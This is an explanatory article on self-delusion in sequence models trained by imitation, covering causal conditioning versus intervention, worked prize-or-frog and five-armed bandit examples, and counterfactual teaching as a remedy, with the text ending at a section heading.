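# Training sequence models on interventional data to remove self-delusion

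## What is self-delusion, and what must a model learn to avoid it?

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Large language models predict the next word or word fragment of a text, but the method also works on other records, such as a driver's steering logged alongside camera images, or the movements of a robot arm guided by a person. A model that predicts what a skilled person would do next can also serve as a controller. A program draws an action at random from the model's predicted probabilities, carries it out, adds the action and its result to the record, and runs the model again on the longer record.

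This is a form of imitation learning. The simplest way to train such a model is behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the demonstrator's next action from recorded trajectories. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model should copy (many papers call it the "expert"). The learner is the sequence model that trains on the recordings and then acts.

Self-delusion, also called auto-suggestive delusion, is one specific way for this to go wrong. Demonstrators usually know things that the recordings leave out. Suppose a driver brakes before a blind bend because a passenger has warned of a stopped lorry, and the log holds only the braking. A model trained on many such logs learns, correctly, that braking before a blind bend is evidence of an obstacle. Then the model drives. It brakes on a random draw, the braking goes into the record, and the model now predicts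 an obstacle that nobody has seen. (A model's "belief", here and in the literature, is just a probability that its predictions imply.)

The hidden information, written θ, is what the demonstrator knew and the learner cannot see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden factors that the demonstrator can observe, which it calls privileged information, from those the demonstrator cannot observe either, which act as noise in the recordings. In these terms, θ is privileged information.

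To avoid self-delusion, a model must treat its own past actions differently from the demonstrator's, even though the two look identical in the record. This difference can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and a very small example can show it.

### The prize-or-frog problem

The example comes from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI company DeepMind. There are two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Three probabilities describe the whole situation:

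- the arrangement: P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2;
- the demonstrator's choice: P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise;
- the outcome: the opened box gives the prize (o = +1) with probability 1 if a = θ, and the frog (o = −1) with probability 1 if not.

The recordings contain the choice a and the outcome o, but not θ. The demonstrator opens box 1 in half of them and box 2 in the other half, and finds a prize every time. A model that fits these recordings perfectly gives each box probability 1/2 before the demonstrator moves. Only θ = 1 is compatible with the demonstrator opening box 1, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and after seeing that choice the model predicts the prize with probability 1. This prediction is always correct for the demonstrator.

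Now the model acts. It has no information about θ, so it still assigns probability 1/2 to each box, and sampling its action is like tossing a coin. Suppose it samples box 1. The program adds "box 1" to the record and runs the model to predict the outcome. By the same calculation as before, the model predicts the prize with probability 1, and it would do the same if it had sampled box 2. The correct probability is 1/2 in both cases, because the chosen box contains a frog half the time.

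The model fits its training data correctly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a larger model, or more recordings of the same kind, would not help, because the fault lies in the structure of the data.

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, shows the mistake. In the prize-or-frog problem, arrows run from θ to the action (the demonstrator chooses based on θ), from θ to the outcome, and from the action to the outcome. Conditioning on an event means updating beliefs on it as evidence, including evidence about its causes. When the demonstrator opens box 1, a model can validly use the action to infer θ, and use θ to predict the outcome, because θ caused the choice. When the learner chooses by tossing a coin, θ has no influence on the choice, so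 there is no arrow from θ to the action. A model that conditions on this choice wrongly treats it as evidence about θ.

The alternative is to treat the action as an intervention, written do(a) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The action is then treated as set from outside, so it is evidence about its effects but not about its causes. *External Validity* (2015) defines intervening on a variable as deleting the function that normally determines it, putting a constant in its place, and keeping the rest of the model unchanged. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) describes the usual graphical account, in which intervening means deleting the arrows that point into the variable.

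With the arrow from θ to the action gone, opening a box leaves the belief about the arrangement where it was, at P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2. The predicted chance of a prize is then an average over the two arrangements:

P(o = +1 | do(a)) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The same comparison works after the learner has seen the outcome, and for demonstrators and outcomes that involve chance. By Bayes' rule, the two possible beliefs about θ are, up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

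P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have taken this action if θ were the case. Self-delusion is multiplying by that factor when the demonstrator did not take the action. In the prize-or-frog problem the factor is either 0 or 1, so the learner becomes certain of its false belief. With a less reliable demonstrator the factor is less extreme, but the learner multiplies by it at every step, so a small bias can grow over a long run of actions. Both lines include the last factor, P(o | θ, a), so a learner that intervenes still learns from the effects of its actions, and only from those effects.

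If the learner can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction, because the action gives no further evidence about θ. The same is nearly true when the observations are detailed enough to reveal θ. A model should not always ignore its own actions, however, because the effect of an intervention depends on the causal direction between action and observation. If somebody filled the boxes after the choice and always put the prize in the chosen one, the recorded frequencies of a and o would be exactly the same, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. But choosing a box would now determine where the prize is, and it would be correct to predict with probability 1 that the prize is in the chosen box.

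Self-delusion is also easy to confuse with other faults of imitation, such as compounding error. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained simulated robots by a version of behavioural cloning that uses only causally safe inputs. It reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% with a body that was harder to control. It fell short because small mistakes carried the robot into places that the demonstrations never covered. A perfect predictor would avoid compounding error but would still delude itself. The paper also describes a simulated ant whose compass reading shifts with a hidden wind. A careless learner treats the reading as a reason to turn, and walks into walls when the wind changes. This learner misreads a sensor rather than its own actions, so its fault is not self-delusion either.

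### Where the idea comes from

Ortega and Braun made this argument before large language models existed, in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008; journal version 2010). They imagine a statistician who fits a model to one data point, x₁, and uses the model to simulate a second, x₂. She would never refit the model on x₂, because the model generated it and it gives her no new information. Then she learns that the source of the data will receive x₂ and produce x₃ in response. x₃ is real data, and it depends on x₂. She therefore has to treat x₂ as an intervention, which means keeping it in the calculation as a cause of x₃ but leaving out the probability of x₂ itself.

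Their application was control. A designer has a set of controllers, each suited to one possible environment, and does not know which environment is the real one. The designer wants a single controller that stays as close as possible to the right specialist. Ortega and Braun measure closeness by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another; it counts the extra bits it takes to encode events with the wrong probabilities. (In the prize-or-frog problem the deluded forecast is infinitely far from the truth on this measure, since it gives probability 0 to a frog that turns up half the time.)

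Minimising the expected divergence in the ordinary way yields a Bayesian mixture of the specialists, whose weights change after every observation and every action. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, point out that this mixture is known to be optimal when the stream contains only inputs, but fails when some of the symbols are the agent's own outputs. Treating past actions as interventions in the minimisation yields a different mixture, whose weights change only after observations. At each step, the controller picks one specialist at random, with probability equal to its current weight, and does what that specialist would do. Ortega and Braun named this the Bayesian control rule. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting observations as effects, given actions as causes.

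Control engineers had managed without any of this because their models treat the controller as external. An action is a setting that selects one distribution over outcomes. The model includes no causes of the action to infer, so the correct formula follows automatically. The problem arises when a single model learns actions and observations together, as sequence models do.

An agent can avoid self-delusion and still explore very inefficiently, as an example from Ortega and Braun shows. One environment gives a reward only after k consecutive A-actions, and the other only after k consecutive B-actions. A controller that plans its exploration can identify its environment in about k steps. An agent following the Bayesian control rule has no evidence for either environment, so it chooses A or B independently and with equal probability at each step. It needs around 2^k steps to complete a rewarded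 run by chance, even though it holds no false beliefs during that time.

Ortega and Braun call inference from one's own actions "logically inconsistent", while *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that update on their own actions on purpose. The causal graph resolves most of this disagreement. If an arrow runs from an unknown to an action, the action is evidence about the unknown. The agents in the 2025 paper are uncertain about the whole universe, including themselves, and an agent's own program is one of the causes of its actions. Its actions are therefore evidence about that program, and about how other agents who reason about it will behave. A learner that imitates someone better informed has no arrow from θ to its actions, because it never saw θ. Ortega and Braun are right about that case, but their statement is too strong in general.

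### Language models

For a language model, the demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, and θ is whatever they knew, meant or felt but did not write down. Douglas and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about a research paper and the model, uncertain who wrote it, guesses at random that the author was "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input. In the training data, people who named a paper's author had mostly looked it up, so their statements were good evidence of who wrote it. The model therefore treats its guess as fact and builds on it, perhaps by describing Maxwell's other work.

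Ortega and colleagues write the same thing out for four words. The user supplies x₁, the model generates x₂, the user supplies x₃, and the model must predict x₄. The correct belief about the hidden information is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is missing because no informed writer chose x₂. The user's reply x₃ does count, and x₂ still matters because the user was replying to it. A model that has only learned to continue human text includes the factor for x₂ anyway.

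Their report opens with an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The chat is an illustration and doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. They say the effect should be small whenever the context is informative about θ. For example, if the prompt includes the paper's title page, the model doesn't have to guess, so it has no guess to mistake for evidence.

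The human nervous system seems to handle a similar problem by labeling its own actions. When the brain issues a movement command, it sends a copy to the sensory system, which helps it distinguish the body's own movements from outside events. One hypothesis is that this is why people cannot tickle themselves. A plain sequence model has no such signal, because its input is a single string of symbols that doesn't show who wrote each one. Chat systems mark whose turn it is, but this helps only if the model has learned in training what the markers imply.

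### The two predictions a model must get right

A learner that acts must predict the outcome of its own action, P(o | do(a)), and the demonstrator's next action given the learner's past ones, P(a′ | do(a), o). It samples its own next action from the second prediction. Both are interventional conditionals, which treat past actions as the learner's own. A model trained on recordings learns the corresponding observational conditionals, P(o | a) and P(a′ | a, o), which treat past actions as the demonstrator's.

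For the next action the correct prediction has this form:

P(a′ | do(a), o) = Σ_θ P(a′ | θ, a, o) · P(θ | do(a), o).

In words: infer θ only from the effects of past actions, then act as the demonstrator would, averaged over what θ may be. This is the interventional policy, and it is the Bayesian control rule again, with θ in place of the unknown environment. The original boxes are too simple to show it at work, because one look inside settles everything. (They also produce an oddity: the demonstrator never finds a frog, so the recordings imply no prediction at all for what to do after finding one.)

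A noisier version of the game is a better example. The demonstrator picks the right box nine times in ten, and the light is so poor that a glimpse into a box is accurate only seven times in ten. The learner chooses at random, opens box 1, and sees what looks like a frog. The prize stays where it is, and the learner may choose again.

| After opening box 1 and glimpsing a frog | Past action read as the demonstrator's | Past action read as the learner's own |
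|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | 79% | 30% |
| Probability of choosing box 1 again | 74% | 34% |
| Predicted chance of glimpsing a prize if the learner opens box 1 again | 69% | 42% |

After seeing evidence against box 1, the deluded learner still returns to it three times out of four, because it treats its own coin toss as stronger evidence than what it saw. Ortega and colleagues found the same persistence in a simulated gambling task with five options.

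A model can get the middle or bottom row right and still get the other wrong. A system that represents θ explicitly could correct both by dropping the factor P(a | θ). A neural network trained to map histories to predictions has no such factor to drop, so it has to learn each prediction from its own examples. It could learn from experience that box 1 will show a prize only 42% of the time and still choose it with probability 74%, if nothing in its training corrected the choice.

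The model also has more to learn. For training, Ortega and colleagues treat a symbol and its intervened version as two separate symbols. Three binary symbols make 8 possible pasts. If either party could have produced each symbol, there are 64 pasts, and each needs its own prediction.

What a model can learn from data depends on who generated them. On-policy data come from the learner's current policy, and off-policy data come from someone else, such as a demonstrator. A record of the learner's actions and their outcomes contains correct answers for P(o | do(a)), because the world supplies the outcomes. It does not contain correct answers for P(a′ | do(a), o), because the next action is also the learner's, and a model trained to predict it would only learn to keep acting as it already does. Demonstrations contain the right next action, but it follows a history that the demonstrator produced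 while knowing θ. To pair the demonstrator's action with a history the learner produced, someone has to let the learner act and then find out what the demonstrator would have done at that point. Ortega and colleagues call this procedure counterfactual teaching.

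## Why are recorded demonstrations not enough?

Counterfactual teaching needs a demonstrator who is available while the learner trains, and most projects have only recordings. Collecting more recordings or training a larger model, the usual remedies when a model trained on recordings performs badly, does not remove self-delusion, because behavioural cloning would still learn the deluded predictions even with unlimited data and a perfect model.

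### What behavioural cloning converges to

Behavioural cloning usually scores a model by log loss: for each action in the recordings, the penalty is −log of the probability that the model gave it. Write h for the history so far and π(a | h) for the model's prediction of the next action. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, splits the average penalty into two parts:

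average loss = H(a | h) + E[ KL( P(a | h) ‖ π(a | h) ) ]

The first part, the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is to someone who sees only the history, and it does not depend on the model. The second part is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies in the recordings and the model's predictions. It falls to zero when π(a | h) = P(a | h), the observational conditional. More recordings improve the estimate of P(a | h), and a larger model can represent it more closely, so both move the model towards the same target.

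Using a different architecture doesn't change the training target either. World-action models, a type of robot controller, first predict what the camera will show and then pick the action that matches that prediction. Yu proves that if such a controller trains on the same recordings and samples faithfully from its predictions, it ends up with the same action probabilities as plain cloning.

The observational conditional correctly describes what the demonstrator does next after taking certain actions, but the learner needs to know what the demonstrator would do next if the learner had taken those actions instead.

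### One pull of a five-armed bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a gambling machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. The version that Ortega and colleagues use has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays a reward with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays with probability 0.25. The hidden information θ is the number of the best arm. The demonstrator knows θ and pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

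The learner doesn't know θ, so its first pull is a uniform random draw. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If the learner conditions on its own pull, it multiplies the prior, the probability of the pull and the probability of an empty result:

- arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030;
- any one other arm is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015, which makes 0.060 for the four together.

Its belief in arm 3 is therefore 0.030 / 0.090 = 0.33, up from 0.20. It then gives arm 3 a probability of 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.667 = 0.267 for the next pull.

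If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, it leaves out the middle factor:

- arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05;
- any one other arm is best: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 0.60 for the four.

Now the belief in arm 3 falls to 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.077, and the probability of pulling it again is 0.6 × 0.077 + 0.1 × 0.923 = 0.138.

So the conditioning learner became more confident in an arm that had just given no reward. The pull itself multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any one other arm by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, while the missing reward only divides them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so each failed pull doubles the odds. After five failures in a row, the conditioning learner's belief in arm 3 is 89%, and it pulls the arm again with probability 0.54. The intervening learner's belief is 0.1%.

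A learner that has settled on a wrong arm still pulls the right one about once in ten tries, but those pulls are not enough to correct it. With the evidence from both arms counted, its odds on the wrong arm over the right one still grow by a factor of about 1.7 per pull on average.

Ortega and colleagues published three runs each of conditioning and intervening agents. Each run lasted twenty pulls, and arm 1 was the best arm. One conditioning agent pulled arm 3 nineteen times and never tried arm 1. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 once. The third happened to settle on arm 1. All three intervening agents switched between arms at first, but each chose arm 1 for at least eight of its last ten pulls.

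The three short runs are only an illustration, and they used the exact formulas rather than a trained network. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, by behavioural cloning on the same bandit. They generated fresh demonstrations for every training update, so the network could not overfit a small dataset. The network learned to match the conditioning formula closely, but it did much worse than the demonstrator when it had to choose the arms itself.

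Delusions of this kind can persist over time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) shows a version of the bandit problem in which the conditioning agent picks an arm at random and keeps repeating it. After 2,000 pulls, it is still right only one time in five.

Swamy and colleagues also found that a longer memory can make cloning worse. In a simulated running task, the demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running above or below that speed. Cloning from the last five time steps gave lower average performance than cloning from the current state alone. A model without memory can't mistake its past actions for evidence, though it also can't learn from their effects. They connect this result to driving research that reports models repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.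 That connection is less certain, since a model may also copy its last action because consecutive actions in the recordings are usually alike.

### Why a recording cannot supply the missing label

Suppose a designer tries counterfactual teaching with recordings instead of a live demonstrator. In the first recording, the demonstrator starts by pulling arm 1. The model predicts the first pull, and the designer applies the penalty −log P(arm 1). This step is sound because nobody has acted yet, so the demonstrator's first pull is a correct label for an empty history.

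Then the model draws its own action and gets arm 3. The recording contains the result of pulling arm 1 and the demonstrator's next move after that. It is of no use from this point on because it doesn't contain the reward arm 3 would have given, or what this demonstrator would have done after seeing the model pull it.

The designer could look for another recording that starts with arm 3 and continue from there, but Ortega and colleagues point out that this recording may have a different θ. In the bandit, arm 3 is the best arm 20% of the time when the learner draws it at random, but 0.12 / 0.20 = 60% of the time among recordings that start with it, because the demonstrator usually had a reason to pull it. A model trained on spliced sequences therefore learns the same predictions as one trained by ordinary cloning. Discarding every recording in which the learner's draw differs from the demonstrator's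 move doesn't help, because arm 3 is still the best arm in 60% of the remaining recordings that start with it.

It is tempting to blame gaps in the data, but the bandit has none. The demonstrator pulls every arm at least occasionally, and every arm sometimes pays and sometimes doesn't, so a large enough dataset contains every possible sequence. What is wrong is how often each θ lies behind a given sequence:

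| Out of 10,000 runs, those that begin with arm 3 and no reward | Arm 3 is best | Another arm is best | Share with arm 3 best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator pulls | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| The learner pulls at random | 100 | 1,200 | 7.7% |

Ten times as many recordings would give counts of 3,000 and 6,000, and the share would still be 33%. A designer who knew θ for each recording could correct the counts by dividing each by the probability of the demonstrator's pull. This gives 300 / 0.6 = 500 and 600 / 0.1 = 6,000, so the corrected share is 500 / 6,500 = 7.7%. But the divisor depends on θ, which the recordings don't include.

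The same problem affects the learner's other task, predicting the outcome of its own action. In the prize-or-frog problem, the recordings looked the same whether the prize was already in the chosen box or somebody put it there after the choice. Yu proves that two different worlds can produce identical recordings even when the recordings include every action, so no amount of computing power would be enough to tell from them which world is real.

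A hidden θ is a different problem from missing coverage, where the demonstrator never takes some action and the recordings don't show that action's effects. More varied demonstrations can fix missing coverage, but handling a hidden θ requires interventions or further assumptions. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, though Vuorio and colleagues later proved that it is possible in principle under strong assumptions.

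### When self-delusion is negligible

Self-delusion comes only from the factor P(a | θ), so it is small when this factor hardly varies with θ or when other evidence outweighs it.

The factor disappears if the demonstrator acted only on what is in the recordings. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves that the observational and interventional predictions of the next state are then the same for every action the recordings cover. Variables unknown to the learner may still affect the outcome, as long as they influence the action only through the recorded history. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without this condition the two predictions can differ, for both state changes and rewards.

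*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a demonstrator faced five variables with unknown causal links. It first changed each variable in turn, then used what it found to maximize one of them, so the recording contained everything it knew about the links. In the training data, variable D never influenced variable E. When the cloned agent was tested on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, it discovered the link by experiment and earned close to the best possible reward.

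Recordings of a learning algorithm at work have the same advantage, since the algorithm starts out not knowing its task. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) observes that the actions in these recordings can serve as training labels, so no expert has to provide more.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general result in favour of cloning, but it also depends on nothing being hidden. It proves that when cloning uses log loss, the gap between the learner and a deterministic demonstrator shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. This assumption fails when the demonstrator's choices depend on θ, because no function of the recorded history alone can reproduce them.

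A designer could make the assumption true by hiding θ from the demonstrator too. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tried this for another purpose. People steered a robot arm to insert square and star-shaped pegs, either with a full camera view or with the shape of the hole masked out. On two new shapes, robots cloned from the full-view demonstrations succeeded 20% and 17% of the time, and robots cloned from the masked ones succeeded 100% and 96% of the time. The gain came from the searching movements that the masked demonstrators had to make. The recordings kept the unmasked images in both cases, so nothing was hidden from the robots and the experiment did not test self-delusion. The results suggest that restricting what a demonstrator sees need not make the recordings less useful, although too much visual noise cut the demonstrators' own success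 rate to 58%.

Even if the demonstrator knew more, the observations may still reveal θ, as a camera image of the stopped lorry would. In the bandit, suppose the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%. One failed pull would then divide the odds that the arm is best by 99, and the spurious factor of 6 would hardly matter. The conditioning learner would pull the arm again with probability 0.107, and the intervening learner with probability 0.101.

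Between these extremes, the size of the problem depends on how much the demonstrator's actions reveal about θ compared with how much the effects of those actions reveal. Vuorio and colleagues varied both in the bandit, with demonstrators ranging from perfectly reliable to random and rewards from certain to a coin toss. The interventional policy performed about as well as the demonstrator across the range, but the conditioning policy did so only where the demonstrator was noisier than the rewards. Collecting data from more reliable demonstrators therefore produces stronger delusions. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that cloning still worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the demonstrator made more mistakes, though the boundary between success and failure was sharp.

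The evidence available to a model also changes from moment to moment within a task. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, even where none is visible. The forecast affects their speed along the whole route, but the road gives evidence of ice only where the tyres slip. If a car trained on recordings of these drivers happens to be going fast, it can infer from its own speed that there is no ice, and nothing will contradict that inference until it reaches a slippery patch.

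## How does counterfactual teaching work, and why does it succeed?

In counterfactual teaching, the demonstrator stays available throughout training so that it can respond to whatever the learner does. Its responses provide the labels that recordings lack.

### The training procedure

Ortega and colleagues train the learner over many episodes, each with its own θ. The designer needs a way to draw θ at random, an environment that responds as θ dictates, and a demonstrator who can choose an action at any point in an episode. In a simulated task the designer sets θ, so a program that reads θ can often play the demonstrator. An episode runs like this:

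1. The designer draws θ and shows it to the demonstrator but not to the learner.
2. From the history so far, the learner computes a probability for each action that the demonstrator might choose now.
3. The learner samples its own action from those probabilities.
4. The demonstrator, who sees θ and the same history, names the action it would take. The learner receives a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to that action, and the program then discards the demonstrator's action.
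5. The learner's own action goes into the history, and the environment carries it out.
6. The learner predicts the outcome. The environment reveals the real one, which sets a second log-loss penalty and joins the history. The episode continues from step 2.

The penalty in step 4 is the counterfactual signal, because it concerns an action that nobody carried out. It depends only on how much probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's choice, not on which action the learner sampled. The penalty in step 6 is the factual signal, because the outcome actually followed the learner's action. Training on this signal is called factual teaching.

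Suppose arm 1 is the best arm in the five-armed bandit. The learner starts with no information, so it gives each arm probability 0.2, and it samples arm 3. The demonstrator names arm 1, and the learner receives a penalty of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The program then pulls the learner's choice, arm 3, rather than arm 1. A fully trained learner would predict a reward with probability 0.35, while one that treated its own pull as evidence about which arm is best would predict 0.55. The pull gives no reward, and the history now records arm 3 and that result. The demonstrator, who still knows that arm 1 is best, then names its next choice.

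Behavioural cloning uses the same loop, except that it records the demonstrator's action in the history and discards the learner's. The network, the loss and the demonstrator can all stay the same, so self-delusion depends on which of the two actions the program records in step 5.

A network learns by gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would alter the penalty. In counterfactual teaching, no gradient may pass through the action sampled in step 3. Otherwise the network could lower its later penalties by changing what it does as well as what it predicts, for instance by steering towards situations where the demonstrator is easy to predict. Its action probabilities would then stop matching the demonstrator's. Sampling from a short list of actions normally blocks the gradient. With continuous actions such as steering angles, software can often trace a sample back to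 the parameters, so the designer has to block that path explicitly. Ortega and colleagues describe this block as the way the program represents an intervention, in which the action enters the history as a given, with no link to whatever produced it.

The designer fixes the parameters after training, but the learner can still adapt to a new θ because its predictions depend on the history and it has trained on many values of θ. If the designer only wants a policy, the counterfactual signal may be enough. Ortega and colleagues note that the designer could then drop the penalty in step 6, or keep it as an aid to learning.

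### Why the loss leads to the interventional policy

The proof follows a single history through training and works out which prediction would minimise the average penalty there. Take a history h of two steps, with actions a₁ and a₂ and outcomes o₁ and o₂. Write P for the learner's probabilities and Q for the true probabilities of θ, the demonstrator and the environment. The action that the demonstrator names at the third step is ā₃. An episode has a particular θ, passes through h and receives the label ā₃ with probability

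Q(θ) · P(a₁) · Q(o₁ | θ, a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁, o₁) · Q(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂) · Q(ā₃ | θ, h).

The learner's two factors, P(a₁) and P(a₂ | a₁, o₁), do not contain θ, because the learner never saw it. Its second action may still be correlated with θ, since a learner that gets nothing from arm 3 tends to try another arm. But this correlation arises only because θ affects the outcome, and the outcome is already in the history, so the learner's next action is independent of θ given the history.

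The learner cannot see θ when it makes its prediction, so the penalties it receives at h are an average over all values of θ. Factors without θ can move outside that average:

P(a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁, o₁) · Σ_θ Q(θ) · Q(o₁ | θ, a₁) · Q(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂) · Q(ā₃ | θ, h).

Inside the sum, the terms before the label are the prior on θ and the probability of each outcome. Their product is proportional to Q(θ | do(a₁, a₂), o₁, o₂), the belief that comes from treating both actions as interventions. If the demonstrator had produced the history, the factors Q(a₁ | θ) and Q(a₂ | θ, a₁, o₁) would replace the learner's factors. Because they depend on θ, they would have to stay inside the sum and would produce the deluded belief.

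The whole expression therefore equals

w(h) · Q(ā₃ | do(a₁, a₂), o₁, o₂),

where w(h) is the probability that a training episode passes through h. The expected penalty at this history is

L(h) = w(h) · { −Σ_ā₃ Q(ā₃ | do(a₁, a₂), o₁, o₂) · log P(ā₃ | h) }.

The part in braces is a cross-entropy. Like the cloning loss, it is smallest when the two distributions agree, that is, when

P(ā₃ | h) = Q(ā₃ | do(a₁, a₂), o₁, o₂).

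This is the interventional policy, and the same argument works for a history of any length. It also works for outcomes, where the factual signal leads the learner to Q(o₃ | do(a₁, a₂, a₃), o₁, o₂). The learner only fits the frequencies of the labels, which already reflect the correct inference about θ. It never represents θ or applies Bayes' rule explicitly.

The bandit shows this in counts. The previous section counted the runs, out of 10,000, that begin with arm 3 and no reward. The demonstrator names the best arm 60% of the time and any other given arm 10% of the time, so its next choice follows directly:

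| Who made the first pull | Arm 3 is best | Another arm is best | Demonstrator names arm 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator | 300 | 600 | 180 + 60 = 240 of 900 (26.7%) |
| The learner, at random | 100 | 1,200 | 60 + 120 = 180 of 1,300 (13.8%) |

A network trained on the learner's episodes therefore converges to 0.138 for arm 3, the value that the formula for the intervening learner gives, while a network trained on recordings converges to 0.267. Training on the learner's episodes also removes the oddity in the prize-or-frog problem, because a learner that opens boxes at random finds a frog half the time, and whenever it does, the demonstrator names the other box.

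The correction is weak at first and grows as the delusion gets worse. After one failed pull, a deluded learner predicts 0.267 instead of the correct 0.138, and its average extra penalty is about 0.05 (using natural logarithms). After five failed pulls of the same arm, it predicts 0.54 instead of 0.10, and the extra penalty is about 0.44.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer and that training finds it. It also assumes that w(h) is above zero, because a history that never occurs in training contributes no penalty, so the learner's prediction there is arbitrary. The demonstrator must also be able to answer sensibly after histories it would not have produced itself.

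The choice of loss function matters too. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), covers a closely related procedure in which the label is always the best action. With log loss, the ideal learner reproduces the distribution of likely best actions and can sample from it. With squared error it outputs their average, and with absolute error their median. If the best action is to steer hard left or hard right, depending on θ, the average is to drive straight, which is wrong in both cases.

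As a side effect, counterfactual teaching also trains the model to treat every past action as its own, including actions that are not. Given a recording of the demonstrator pulling arm 3 five times, the model will learn from the rewards and ignore the choices, even though they are excellent evidence here. Ortega and colleagues point out that this training does not capture predictions that condition on past actions. A model that needs to watch a demonstrator and later act for itself has to learn both these predictions and the ones that treat past actions as its own.

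### Whose actions may go into the history

The weight w(h) multiplies the whole penalty at a history, so it affects how much that history counts in training but not which prediction is best there. The learner's action probabilities appear only in this weight, so the actions in the history need not come from the learner, as long as whoever chose them did not know θ.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their model reads a set of past actions and results from one task and predicts the best action, which the designer supplies as a label. They call a source of histories compliant if each action depends on the hidden task only through the history so far. Any two compliant sources that can produce the same histories lead to the same ideal predictor. One could be random play and the other a learning algorithm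 that starts with no knowledge of the task. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, one decision function minimises the expected loss whichever rule generated the past actions.

Histories that contain a demonstrator's choices are not compliant. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on bandit histories in which the best arm made up a varying share of the actions, with the same kind of label as before. On data that someone else had collected, the first model behaved like Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that acts on a random draw from its current beliefs. The second behaved more like a cautious algorithm that avoids arms with little data. This helped in the test because the new data also came partly from an expert, and an arm that an expert pulls often is probably good. But the same model would be deluded if it had chosen the actions in the history itself. A label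 from an informed demonstrator therefore prevents self-delusion only if an uninformed party produced the history before it.

Random actions are good enough in principle, but the learner's own actions are better in practice because a finite network trained on finite data is accurate only on histories similar to those common in its training data. Once a learner has found the best arm, it pulls it about 60% of the time, while a random chooser pulls it 20% of the time. A run of twenty pulls of that arm is therefore 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely under the learner. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier performance guarantee for such models contains a mismatch factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

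Labeling the learner's own rollouts, the trajectories it produces when it acts, also puts the labels where they are most useful. After a first failure, a learner that conditions on its own pulls makes four more failed pulls of the same arm about 13 times as often as a random chooser, and about 120 times as often as a learner that treats its pulls as interventions. The more deluded the learner is, the more often it reaches the histories where its penalty is largest.

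Wang and colleagues use histories from both a preset rule and the current model. For the first 50 rounds of a 130-round run, the preset rule chooses all the actions in the histories. In the simplest version, it chooses them uniformly at random. After that, a third of the histories still come from the preset rule and the rest come from the current model. Wang and colleagues keep using the preset rule because generating histories with the model takes longer.

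When a learner produces its own training data, each update changes the histories that the next update trains on, so training can oscillate. Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network avoids this because the best prediction for each history does not depend on how often that history occurs. They saw no oscillation in their experiments. The argument is weaker for a small network. If it cannot make the best prediction for every history, it has to trade accuracy on some histories for accuracy on others, and that trade-off depends on how often each history occurs.

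### DAgger and FORWARD

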